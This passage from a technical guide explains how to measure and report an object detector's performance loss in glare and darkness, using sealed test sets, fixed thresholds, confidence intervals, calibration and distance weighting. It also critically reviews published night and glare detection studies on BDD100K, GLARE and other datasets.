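The remedy is to collect two sets for each lighting group, from different drives and places. Developers can use the first freely to choose thresholds and study failures. Someone outside the team keeps the second and runs the evaluation. Before each run, the team writes down the detector version, operating threshold, IoU limit and measure it will report. The keeper logs the run and returns only the overall figures for each group, without images or lists of missed objects. A further protection, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, which prevents developers from tuning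 the detector to small chance differences.

As a related safeguard, the US braking rule lets testers choose any speed within a range, such as 10 to 60 km/h for a crossing pedestrian, so a manufacturer cannot tune a car to a single speed. Its lighting limits protect less well against such tuning, because a manufacturer knows in advance that no test will take place at 10 lux or with a low sun ahead.

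Once developers have examined the sealed images or made several decisions based on their scores, those images should move to the development set and be replaced with images from new drives. Images with low sun ahead take the longest to replace because each clear morning or evening offers at most an hour or two of that light, so it makes sense to record more of them than the first test needs and keep the surplus sealed.

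## Calculating the performance loss and its uncertainty

The calculation starts with ordinary validation images, because a team has to fix the operating threshold before it scores any reserved set.

### One threshold and one evaluation program

Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation images. That choice implies a price for a missed object. Suppose one miss is as bad as *λ* false alarms, and a box has a probability *p* of being correct. Keeping the box costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs *λp*. As Taylor and colleagues show, the system should therefore keep every box for which

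*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

In their data, the highest F1 corresponded to a *λ* of about 1.8, which treats a miss as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. The highest F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, corresponded to about 6.2. A team that considers a missed pedestrian ten times as bad as a false warning should keep every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or about 9%, so the F1 threshold would be too high for it.

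The team then fixes the threshold and uses it for every lighting condition. Choosing the best threshold for each held-out set would not show how the detector performs on the road, because a car has no labelled images of the glare it encounters.

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) measured how much the best threshold changes with image condition. They ran a small person detector on COCO photographs and on copies with 17 kinds of simulated damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The threshold with the highest F1 was about 0.27 on the original photographs and 0.05 on coarsely pixelated ones. Over the 18 conditions, F1 averaged 0.641 with the threshold fixed at its value for undamaged images and 0.662 with the best threshold for each condition. Knowing the condition perfectly would therefore have raised F1 by only 0.021 on average,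 although the gain may be larger in individual conditions.

All conditions also need the same evaluation program. Taylor and colleagues scored the YOLOv8x detector on the same 5,000 COCO images in several ways. AP was 53.2 with the detector's standard software and 45.1 with another published program, which removed more overlapping boxes and rescaled the rest with a slight error. When that program processed eight images at a time, the rescaling error grew and AP fell to 10.7.

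The result also depends on how the program averages recall across images. If a detector finds nine of ten cars in one image and misses the only car in another, pooling the cars gives a recall of 9/11, or 0.82, while averaging the two images' recalls gives 0.45. Pooling is usually easier to interpret, but either method works if the team uses it throughout.

### A worked example

An invented test gives these results at a frozen threshold:

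| | Daylight | Glare | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2,000 | 500 | |
| Found | 1,800 | 300 | |
| Missed | 200 | 200 | |
| False boxes | 200 | 20 | |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.17 |

The absolute loss of recall is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. The relative loss is 0.30/0.90, or 33%. The same change quadruples the share of missed objects, from 10% to 40%, but a supplier will probably prefer to report the 33% loss.

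Relative loss can favour a weak detector. If a second detector's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.45, its relative loss is only 25%, but it finds fewer objects in glare than the first detector. A report of relative loss should therefore also give the score itself. Michaelis and colleagues, for example, publish both mPC, the mean score over all their simulated corruptions, and rPC, which is mPC divided by the score on clean images.

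Precision rose even though the detector got worse. For every 100 objects, the number of correct boxes fell from 90 to 60, a drop of a third, while the number of false boxes fell from 10 to 4, a drop of 60%. This can happen when glare lowers all the confidence scores, because false boxes tend to start with lower scores and a larger share of them falls below the threshold. Taylor and colleagues cite a real case in which misses were the main problem. A detector that Oksuz and colleagues (2023) trained on one driving collection and tested on another missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its boxes were wrong.

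A limit on false boxes does not protect against such a failure. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a target for lidar detectors that limits the average share of wrong boxes per frame. A frame without boxes counts as zero, so a detector that draws boxes in only 4% of frames meets a 5% limit even if every box is wrong. When Patel and Jung applied thresholds from one condition to another, the thresholds that still met the limit rejected most of the correct boxes.

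Glare can also add false boxes. In *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), one detector's precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513 in simulated glare from water. The number of false boxes per image measures this effect more directly than precision, which also depends on how many objects the images contain.

### Why mAP belongs beside recall

mAP does not change when all confidence scores fall evenly, so it can stay the same even when recall at the operating threshold drops steeply. It also counts correct boxes that the deployed system will discard.

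Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, YOLO11n had the highest mAP but a lower F1 at the fixed threshold than YOLOv10n, because it raised more false alarms. Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *RipBench*, which tested detectors on beach videos of rip currents. RT-DETR-l had a higher F2 than YOLO26-x at the frozen thresholds (0.535 against 0.507) but a lower AP at an IoU limit of 0.5 (0.448 against 0.479). This second reversal is weak evidence, because both gaps are about as large as the differences between repeated training runs of the same model.

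mAP is still useful for finding the cause of a loss. If recall falls but mAP holds, the detector probably still draws the right boxes with lower scores, and a different threshold could help. If both fall, many boxes are missing, misplaced or lost among false ones.

A team can check this more directly by recording the highest score of any matching box for each object. In the worked example, suppose 80 of the 200 objects missed in glare have a matching box below the threshold and the other 120 have no matching box at any score. Lowering the threshold could raise recall to at most 380/500, or 0.76, but would probably add many false alarms.

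*ContextShift* (2026) applied this check to images in which the researchers had changed the objects' surroundings. Objects tended either to keep a high-scoring box or to lose their box altogether, and lowering the score threshold recovered only some of the lost boxes. Glare may not have the same effect, since it weakens the image of the object itself. Taylor and colleagues also found that lowering the threshold did not recover every object in driving images, where 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001.

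### How much of the loss comes from the light

The two sets in the worked example differ in content as well as light. Small objects make up 20% of the daylight set and 60% of the glare set, perhaps because the team recorded glare on long, straight roads where most cars are far away.

| | Small objects | Other objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in daylight | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Recall in daylight | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
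| Number in glare | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Recall in glare | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.60 |

Small objects are harder to detect in any light, so some of the loss would have appeared without glare. Standardisation removes this part by giving both sets the same mix of objects. With the daylight mix, recall in glare is

0.20 · 0.45 + 0.80 · 0.825 = 0.75

When the mix of object sizes is equal, performance still falls from 0.90 to 0.75, a loss of 0.15. The other 0.15 of the total 0.30 loss comes from object size.

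However, the split between light and object size depends on which mix is used. Applying the glare mix to the daylight results gives 0.60 · 0.70 + 0.40 · 0.95 = 0.80, so light accounts for 0.20 of the loss and object size for only 0.10. Both calculations are correct. The first estimates how glare would affect detection of the objects in the daylight set, and the second estimates how clear light would affect detection of the objects in the glare set. They differ because glare lowers recall by 0.25 for small objects but by only 0.125 for other objects. If a team publishes the recall and number of objects in each group, readers can apply the mix of their own roads. Patel and Jung cite work by Salay and colleagues that splits a detector's error rate over separate conditions in the same way.

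Suitable variables for standardisation are those that the light does not affect, such as the object's class, its distance and whether another object covers part of it. Contrast is unsuitable because glare impairs detection by lowering it, so comparing only objects of equal contrast would remove much of the effect that the test should measure. Box size can also be a problem if annotators draw smaller boxes because glare hides the edges. Using distance instead, or the size of a box from a clearer second exposure, avoids this.

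The method also needs enough objects in every group. Four variables with three levels each make 81 groups, and many will be empty in a set of 500 objects.

### Matched scenes and repeated routes

Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences, while comparing the same objects in two kinds of light also removes unrecorded ones. On a repeated route, this comparison works for parked cars, signs and other objects that stay in place.

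Suppose a car passes 200 parked cars at noon and again with the sun low ahead:

| | Found in glare | Missed in glare |
|---|---|---|
| **Found at noon** | 112 | 68 |
| **Missed at noon** | 8 | 12 |

Recall is 180/200 = 0.90 at noon and 120/200 = 0.60 in glare. The difference comes entirely from the 76 cars that the detector found in only one condition. It found 68 of them at noon and 8 in glare, so the difference is (68 − 8)/200 = 0.30. If the cars were independent, the 95% margin for this difference would be 0.075, compared with 0.080 for two separate samples of 200 cars with the same recalls. Pairing therefore narrows the margin only slightly here. Its main benefit is that differences between the cars cannot explain the loss. In a development set, developers can also study the images of the 68 cars lost in glare.

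For pedestrians and moving cars, it may be better to compare drives on the same route at the same hour on clear and overcast evenings. The sun is equally low and the commuters are roughly the same, but clouds hide the sun on the overcast evenings. The overcast images are also darker, so the comparison tests direct sun against a dull evening rather than against good light. The comparison requires several evenings of each kind, because an accident or a dirty windscreen can spoil a single drive.

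### How many objects a set really contains

Neighbouring video frames mostly show the same objects, so each extra box adds little information. The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*

Here *m* is the number of boxes per track, where a track is one object followed through successive frames. The correlation *r* is the share of the variation in the results that lies between tracks rather than within them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it the same way for repeated runs of programming tasks. If *r* is 0, the boxes are independent. If *r* is 1, the detector finds each object either in every frame or in none, and a track counts as one observation.

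Suppose the 2,000 daylight boxes come from 40 tracks of 50 boxes, with *r* = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 · 0.3 = 15.7, so the boxes are equivalent to 2,000/15.7, or about 127, independent ones. The 500 glare boxes, from ten such tracks, are equivalent to about 32. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from the usual formula, recall ± 1.96 · √(recall · (1 − recall)/*n*), with *n* as either the actual or the effective number of boxes. The intervals for the losses combine the errors of the daylight and glare sets.

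| | Estimate | Boxes as independent | Allowing for tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in daylight | 0.90 | 0.887 to 0.913 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Recall in glare | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Total loss | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Loss with the daylight mix of objects | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.33 |

The correct intervals are four times as wide. The detector clearly does worse on the glare set, but after accounting for object size, the remaining loss could be zero. Someone who treated the boxes as independent would have reported a definite effect of glare. With only ten glare tracks, the formula is approximate, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

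Labelling more frames of the same objects hardly helps. Doubling the boxes per track from 50 to 100 increases the daylight set from 2,000 to 4,000 boxes, but its effective number of boxes rises only from 127 to 130. Labelling 2,000 boxes across 80 tracks, 25 per track, raises the effective number to 244.

The same formula gives the sample size for a planned test. Measuring a recall near 0.60 to within 0.05 requires 369 independent objects. With *r* = 0.3, a team could get equivalent precision from 369 tracks of one box each, 137 tracks of ten boxes each (about 1,370 boxes) or 116 tracks of fifty boxes each (5,800 boxes). A pilot recording can provide a first estimate of *r*.

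### Resampling whole drives

Tracks from the same drive are not independent, and the bootstrap accounts for this without a formula for the correlation. For a set of 30 drives, a computer draws 30 drives at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the images from each drive together. It calculates recall for this sample and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The method also works for precision, standardised recall and mAP, for which there is no simple formula for the confidence interval.

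Dumitriu and colleagues tested detectors on 9,559 frames from 71 videos. They resampled whole videos rather than frames, because detectors tended to succeed or fail on whole videos. Their best detector had an F2 of 0.715, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.83. In tests of video models, *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) found that resampling whole videos instead of single trials made intervals up to 2.12 times as wide.

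When two detectors run on the same drives, evaluators should calculate the difference between their scores within each resample. A difficult drive then lowers both scores and has less influence on the difference. In the rip current test, one of the best models that outlined currents pixel by pixel had an F2 of 0.661, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.79 that overlaps most of the detector's. Even so, the interval for the difference of 0.054 ran from 0.012 to 0.140, excluding zero. If the same drives contain both daylight and glare images, the same method can reduce the uncertainty in the performance loss.

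The bootstrap is unreliable with very few drives. Five drives allow only 126 different resamples, and if none of the five had severe glare, none of the resamples will either. Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences as the independent units in two well-known driving collections, KITTI and nuScenes, and found that neither was large enough to show that their detector met any of the limits on wrong boxes. The same data seemed to give clear answers when they counted frames instead. Their test can show that the detector meets the target in the new condition, show that it fails, or be inconclusive, as it will be for many lighting groups.

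Testing several groups makes a chance finding more likely. If a team tests seven independent lighting groups, the probability that all seven 95% intervals contain their true values is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. It helps to name the most important comparison before the test.

Resampling drives does not account for randomness in training. Dumitriu and colleagues trained one medium-sized detector three times with different random seeds and got F2 scores of 0.504, 0.473 and 0.423. A buyer who tests one finished detector can ignore this variation, but anyone who claims that a new training method works better at night needs several training runs of both the new method and the one it is compared with.

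### When there are no misses

The usual formula and the bootstrap both fail if the detector finds every object in a set. The formula gives a margin of zero, and resampling cannot produce a miss that the data do not contain. The rule of three instead gives a simple upper limit on the true miss rate, *p*. The probability of no misses among *n* independent objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

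A detector that finds all 300 independent pedestrians in a set may miss up to 1% of pedestrians, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 requires testing it on 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss. If the 2,000 daylight boxes had contained no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 3/127, or 2.4%, rather than 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on recall when a detector finds nothing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's bootstrap gave an interval from 0 to 0 for detectors that found none of the 337 people in 101 images darkened to the level of a dim dusk. The rule puts the upper limit at 0.9% if the people count as independent, or 3% if only the images do.

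### Box accuracy

An object can count as found even though its box is too inaccurate for the rest of the system. For example, some systems estimate distance from the lower edge of the box. With a level camera 1.4 metres above a flat road and an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60°, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 47 pixels below the horizon. If poor light hides her shoes and the lower edge of the box is 5 pixels too high, the system estimates her distance as 56 metres. The IoU is still about 0.91, so the box would pass even a strict test.

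Comparing the average IoU of all detected objects in daylight and glare can be misleading. The objects the detector still finds in glare tend to be large and clear, so average IoU may rise as recall falls. Comparing only objects detected in both conditions avoids this problem, but it requires a repeated route or simulated glare. Otherwise, a team can at least compare objects of similar size.

Box accuracy also depends on how precisely people can draw the boxes. In a blind comparison by Dumitriu and colleagues, two experts' boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 for 98% of rip currents, but at least 0.75 for only 68%. Cars have much sharper edges than rip currents, at least in good light. If two annotators independently label a few hundred objects in glare, their agreement shows which IoU thresholds still make sense.

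### Confidence calibration

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct boxes, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score near 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups the boxes by score, finds the absolute difference between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its number of boxes.

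In the worked example, suppose 200 of the 320 glare boxes have an average score of 0.85 and 196 of them are correct, a share of 0.98. The other 120 have an average score of 0.60 and 104 are correct, a share of 0.87. The calibration error is

(200/320) · 0.13 + (120/320) · 0.27 = 0.18

The scores are too low in both groups, which fits the high precision and suggests that a lower threshold might recover some objects.

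Calibration in one condition does not carry over to others. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on images from the BDD100K collection to estimate the probability that each box is correct. On new BDD100K images, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. On images of real fog from another collection, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were correct. A user who accepts ten false alarms to avoid one miss would keep boxes with an estimated probability of at least 9.1%. But if the true probability at that cutoff is 17%, there are only about five false alarms for each correct box, so the system drops boxes that the user would want to keep.

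Good calibration does not make up for low recall, because calibration error is calculated without the objects the detector missed. Taylor and colleagues report that Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) corrected a detector's confidence scores on street images with simulated fog. After the correction, a calibration error that includes box accuracy fell from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

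### Misses weighted by distance

Recall counts a pedestrian 15 metres ahead the same as a car 150 metres away. The table shows two detectors that each miss 200 of 500 objects in glare.

| Distance | Objects | Missed by the first | Missed by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 30–80 m | 200 | 60 | 80 |
| Over 80 m | 200 | 130 | 80 |

Both detectors have a recall of 0.60, but the second misses four times as many nearby objects as the first. At 50 km/h, a car that starts to brake after one second and slows by 7 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop, so missing a nearby object leaves little or no room. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for near, middle and far objects, the weighted miss rate is 0.29 for the first detector and 0.40 for the second.

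The ranking can depend on the choice of weights. With equal weights, the detectors tie. On a motorway, the middle row should count for much more, because the stopping distance at 100 km/h is 83 metres under the same assumptions. Any weighted total should therefore appear alongside the misses for each distance.

For video, it is also useful to measure the distance at which the detector first finds an object in, say, three frames in a row. If glare delays this detection by half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 7 metres closer by then.

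### What a test report must state

- The detector version, the size of the input images, and the settings for removing overlapping boxes.
- The operating threshold, the images and rule used to choose it, and confirmation that it stayed the same in every condition.
- The evaluation program, the IoU limit, the treatment of confused classes and uncertain areas, and whether averages are over objects or images.
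- The measured limits of each lighting group, with its numbers of objects, images, tracks, drives, dates and places.
- The numbers of found objects, misses and false boxes in each group, from which readers can recalculate precision and recall.
- False alarms per image, and mAP with its IoU limits and classes.
- The absolute loss and the ordinary-light score it starts from, with the relative loss as an optional addition.
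- Recall by object size and distance, and the mix of objects used for any standardised result.
- A confidence interval for each main result, and whether it treats boxes, tracks or drives as independent.
- Box accuracy and calibration error in each group.
- How annotators labelled objects that were hard to see, and how well two annotators agreed.
- How often the team had already used the reserved set, and how many detector versions it tried.
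- The lighting conditions that the test did not cover.

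## Losses measured on real images

Most published studies report one mAP per lighting condition, without a confidence interval or the recall at a fixed threshold. Their tables still show a good deal about the effects of real darkness and glare, provided the reader checks what else differed between the sets of images.

### How many night images a detector needs

Xu compared five training sets, ranging from only day images to an even mix of day and night images. Each set contained 40,000 BDD100K images, so a higher night score can't come from a larger training set.

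| Day images | Night images | mAP@0.5 at night | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 10.1 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 1.4 |

The first 5,000 night images, an eighth of the set, accounted for 10.1 of the 13.7 points gained. A detector can therefore do much better at night than one trained only on day images, even if night scenes are a small part of its training data. If a supplier says a product "includes night data", it is worth asking how much.

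Xu gives no daytime scores for these detectors, so the table shows how much training contributes at night but not how much performance drops from day to night. He also trained for 20 passes through the images, a tenth as many as Pavlitska and colleagues used on the same collection, and longer training might change the gap.

There is a smaller doubt about Xu's 40,000 "day" images. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) reports 36,728 daytime training images in BDD100K, so Xu's set must include duplicates or images with another label, perhaps dawn or dusk.

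### Separating hard images from unfamiliar ones

A detector trained by day can fail at night because night images are harder or because it has seen too few of them. Pavlitska and colleagues provide the numbers to separate the two, although their own interest was in combining detectors. They trained detectors on about 25,000 day images, on the same number of night images, and on both sets together. They then tested each one on 3,929 day images and 3,929 night images. YOLOv7x, the largest detector in the study, had these mAP@0.5 scores after starting from weights trained on COCO:

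| Training images | Day test | Night test |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 60.5 | 50.4 |
| Night | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Both (twice as many images) | 60.8 | 57.1 |

The day-trained detector scores 10.1 points lower on night images than on day images. The night-trained detector scores 5.7 points lower on night images than the day-trained detector does on day images, so 5.7 points of the loss come from the night images themselves. The other 4.4 points, the gap between the two detectors on the same night images, come from the training.

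The 5.7 points include more than the effect of darkness, because the night images also show different streets, traffic and distances. The split also depends on which detector serves as the reference. The detector trained on both day and night images loses only 3.7 points at night, but it was trained on twice as many images.

The same calculation works for all eight detector versions in the study. Three started from random weights ("from scratch") and five from COCO weights.

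| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Loss at night after day training | Part due to training | Loss after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny, from scratch | 6.2 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| YOLOv9-S | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv9c | 25.3 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| YOLOv9c, from scratch | 25.3 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| YOLOv9-E | 57.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| YOLOv7 | 63.9 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
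| YOLOv7x | 71.3 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| YOLOv7x, from scratch | 71.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

All eight detectors lose between 7 and 12 points after day-only training and less than 4 after training on both day and night images. Adding night images to the training set helped the two smallest detectors most, raising the night score of YOLOv7-tiny by 10.9 points and that of YOLOv9-S by 10.3, compared with 4.7 to 7.8 for the larger detectors. This may explain part of Xu's large gain, since YOLOv5s is also small.

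COCO weights halved the training part of the loss for YOLOv9c but made no such difference for YOLOv7x. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so differences of about a point between rows could be due to chance.

Detectors trained on night images also perform worse by day than those trained on day images. By day, the night-trained YOLOv7x scores 9.2 points below the day-trained one, about twice the 4.4 points by which the day-trained model trails at night. The gap is larger by day in all eight cases. This may be because the textures and outlines in day images remain partly visible at night, while a detector trained at night has learned to rely on lamps and reflections that are missing by day, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

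In the study's night images, the day-trained YOLOv7x drew about 18.8 boxes per image and the night-trained one 18.2. The day-trained detector's lower mAP must therefore come from more of its boxes being false, misplaced or badly ranked, rather than from drawing fewer boxes. An operator who monitored only the number of detections would not have noticed the loss.

### Dawn and dusk

Twilight had little effect on scores in these tests. Seven of the eight day-trained detectors scored between 1.2 and 2.1 points lower at dawn and dusk than by day, and YOLOv9-E scored 1.0 point higher. Every detector scored higher on the undefined images than on either day or night images. The table in Pavlitska and colleagues' paper therefore doesn't support their statement that performance on the dawn/dusk and undefined images was systematically lower for all models.

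In their combined system, a small network sets how much weight the day-trained and night-trained detectors get for each image. For dawn and dusk, it also mostly gave more weight to the day-trained one. BDD100K's dawn/dusk label therefore seems to describe images that look more like day than night, though it still doesn't isolate those with low sun.

The source of the twilight images is unclear. The paper names BDD100K's official validation set as the source of its test data, but that set has 10,000 images and the paper's test images total 13,673, including 3,939 labelled dawn/dusk and 1,876 labelled undefined. Some of the extra images may come from the official training set. None of the detectors trained on images with those two labels, but they may have trained on day or night images from the same trips.

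### Reference rows in papers on adaptation

Many papers propose ways to adapt detectors to the night without labelled night images. For comparison, their tables usually include a detector trained on real day images and one trained on real night images. These two rows are evidence about the loss whether or not the new method works.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 36,728 day images and got an AP of 13.75 on BDD100K's night images. Training on 27,971 night images gave 17.86. The gap of 4.1 points is close to the 4.4 that Pavlitska and colleagues found for YOLOv7x, but the two are on different scales because Li and colleagues average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while Pavlitska and colleagues use only 0.5. Compared with training on night images, training on day images lowers AP by 23% for Faster R-CNN and 8% for YOLOv7x.

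The scores are also low because Li and colleagues shrank the images from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 512 × 512. A distant car 20 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide, which makes it hard to find in any light. Li and colleagues also average over nine classes, while Xu lists ten for the same collection. Adding a rare tenth class that scores zero would lower an mAP of 50 to 45, even if the detector performed the same on the other nine.

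Li and colleagues' results by class are more informative than the average:

| Class | Trained on day images | Trained on night images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 15.7 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Bus | 18.9 | 26.5 | 7.6 |
| Car | 25.2 | 32.6 | 7.4 |
| Traffic sign | 18.6 | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| Traffic light | 8.3 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| Motorcycle | 6.9 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Rider | 8.7 | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Person | 13.0 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
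| Bicycle | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

Night training helped most with vehicles that carry lamps and least with people and bicycles. The small image may contain too little information about an unlit pedestrian for any training to help, in which case the remedy would be a better camera or headlights. Or the night images may contain too few pedestrians to learn from, since fewer people are out at night, in which case the remedy would be more night images of pedestrians. Reporting only the average gain of 4.1 points would hide how little the most vulnerable road users benefited.

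Li and colleagues call the day-trained row the lower bound and the night-trained row the upper bound. The term "upper bound" is misleading, because in all eight of Pavlitska and colleagues' comparisons, the detector trained on both day and night images beat the night-trained one on night images by 2.1 to 4.0 points. An adaptation method that matches the "upper bound" may therefore still fall short of ordinary training on labelled day and night images.

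### Clear days and clear nights

In BDD100K as a whole, rain and snow can confound comparisons between day and night. The Diverse Weather Dataset, introduced by Wu and Deng in 2022, separates weather from time of day. Developers train detectors only on its Daytime-Sunny images and test them on four other conditions, including Night-Sunny, which contains images taken on clear nights. *GIFT* (2026), a study of how to adapt large pretrained image networks, compares many detectors on this benchmark. The table shows mAP@0.5 over seven classes of vehicles and people for a selection of these detectors.

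| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 36% |
| UFR | 58.6 | 40.8 | 17.8 | 30% |
| G-NAS | 56.1 | 45.0 | 11.1 | 20% |
| EVA-02, frozen | 63.0 | 38.8 | 24.2 | 38% |
| SAM, frozen | 69.7 | 52.9 | 16.8 | 24% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 71.2 | 59.5 | 11.7 | 16% |
| DINOv2, adapted with GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 12.7 | 17% |

UFR and G-NAS are designed to help a detector work in conditions missing from its training images. EVA-02, SAM and DINOv2 are large networks that other teams had already trained on huge image collections. "Frozen" means the network was not changed and only the part that draws the boxes was trained on the Daytime-Sunny images.

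Faster R-CNN and G-NAS have almost equal scores by day but differ by 9.2 points at night, so daytime scores alone give no reason to prefer either. Among the large networks, frozen EVA-02's lead over Faster R-CNN shrinks from 6.8 points by day to 3.0 at night, while frozen DINOv2's lead grows from 15.0 to 23.7. Pretraining on a large collection can evidently help a lot at night, but the collection's size alone doesn't guarantee that.

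For these networks, "trained only on clear days" describes just the images labelled with boxes. The images used in their earlier training may well have included night photographs, so their smaller performance losses don't show that a detector can learn about darkness from daylight images.

The GIFT method raised DINOv2's day score by 4.8 points and its night score by 3.8, so the loss from day to night grew by one point even though the detector improved in both conditions.

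The night scores for GIFT may be slightly too favourable. According to a footnote in the paper, its settings were fixed in advance without any data from the test conditions. But the paper justifies two default settings by how well different values performed on the four test conditions, including Night-Sunny. Performance varied fairly little across those values, so any bias is probably small compared with the gaps between the networks.

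Losses again differ by class. From day to night, Faster R-CNN's score for motorcycles fell 62%, from 46.5 to 17.5, while its score for people fell 28%, from 50.6 to 36.3. A motorcycle at night may be visible mainly as a single lamp, which looks much like the headlight of a distant car. The day and night images don't show the same motorcycles, though, so differences in size and distance could also contribute.

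### Traffic signs in sun glare

Real images with glare are much scarcer than night images. *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) used three dashboard cameras to record about 40 hours of driving around Orlando, Florida. The team kept only 18 minutes of it, because they needed a traffic sign and sun glare in the same picture. The dataset has 2,157 images from 33 videos and covers 41 types of sign, with one labelled sign in each image.

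The team trained seven detectors on GLARE, on the older LISA collection of American traffic signs, which has no strong glare, and on both together. They tested every detector on images with glare.

| Training images | Average mAP@0.5 | Average COCO-style mAP | Range of the COCO-style mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (no strong glare) | 34.7 | 19.4 | 10.0 to 31.2 |
| GLARE | 59.2 | 39.6 | 34.6 to 45.2 |
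| Both | 67.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 to 49.8 |

The paper gives 42.3 as the COCO-style average for training on both, but the seven scores in its own table average 45.3.

The scores of about 40 and 19 both come from images with glare, and the study reports no score in ordinary light, so the experiment doesn't show how much glare lowers a detector's score. The difference of 20.2 points is the benefit of training on images from GLARE instead of LISA, and the two sets differ in more than glare. The GLARE images come from different cameras and a different place, and some of the LISA images are in greyscale. The team also added three altered copies of every GLARE training image, with noise, blur or changed colours, while the description of the LISA training set mentions no such copies.

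The test sets also differ. The detectors trained on LISA were tested only on sign types that occur in both collections, while the others were tested on the whole test set. The averages do not show which group had the easier task.

#### Does the test set contain the training signs?

Gray and colleagues took the most precautions against overlap between training and test images. They reserved five whole videos for the test set. But about half of the sign types appeared in only one video, so reserving that video would have left no training images of those types. For types with too few test images, the team instead used the last frames showing the sign for testing and the earlier frames for training.

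The same physical sign can therefore be in both sets, in almost the same sunlight. The annotators saved every fifth frame, so neighbouring images from a 30-frame-per-second video are a sixth of a second apart. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.3 metres in that time. A detector that has learned how a sign looks at 20 metres should easily find the same sign at 18 metres.

The number of affected images may be small, but mAP gives a type of sign with three test images the same weight as one with 100. If a detector scored 60 on 20 types with overlap and 20 on the other 21, its mAP would be 39.5, almost exactly the published average for training on GLARE. This example is invented, but it shows that overlap can't be ruled out as an explanation from the average alone. Separate scores for the signs in the five reserved videos would show whether overlap explains the result.

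#### What remains of the result

These detectors did poorly on the GLARE images after training on LISA alone, though how poorly depended on their design. With the same training, TOOD scored 31.2 and YOLOX 10.0, a larger difference than the average gain from training on glare images.

One possible explanation is that TOOD started from COCO weights, while the YOLO detectors started from random ones. Gray and colleagues tested this by starting YOLOv8 from COCO weights too. Its score after LISA training fell from 15.0 to 12.6, so pretraining probably wasn't the reason. They suggest further study of TOOD's design.

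The dataset probably leaves out the worst cases, since annotators could label only signs they could make out. It also mixes the four kinds of glare the team describes, which range from a clear ball of sun to bright cloud with no sun visible, and the images are not labeled by kind. A detector that works under bright cloud but fails in direct sun would get a middling score.

The missing comparison could be made mostly from existing footage. The cameras filmed about 40 hours around the same city, most of it without glare, so the footage must contain many signs in ordinary light. Labelling some of them would provide a baseline from the same cameras and streets, and the difference in score would then be a much better measure of the effect of glare.

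### One car as daylight fades

*PaniCar* removed nearly all these differences by filming a single parked car, a grey Ford Fiesta with flashing emergency lights fixed to its roof. A phone five metres away recorded ten 30-second videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded to darkness, and a light meter measured the illuminance for each video. The study did this once with the flashing lights off and once with them on, and ran four detectors on the frames.

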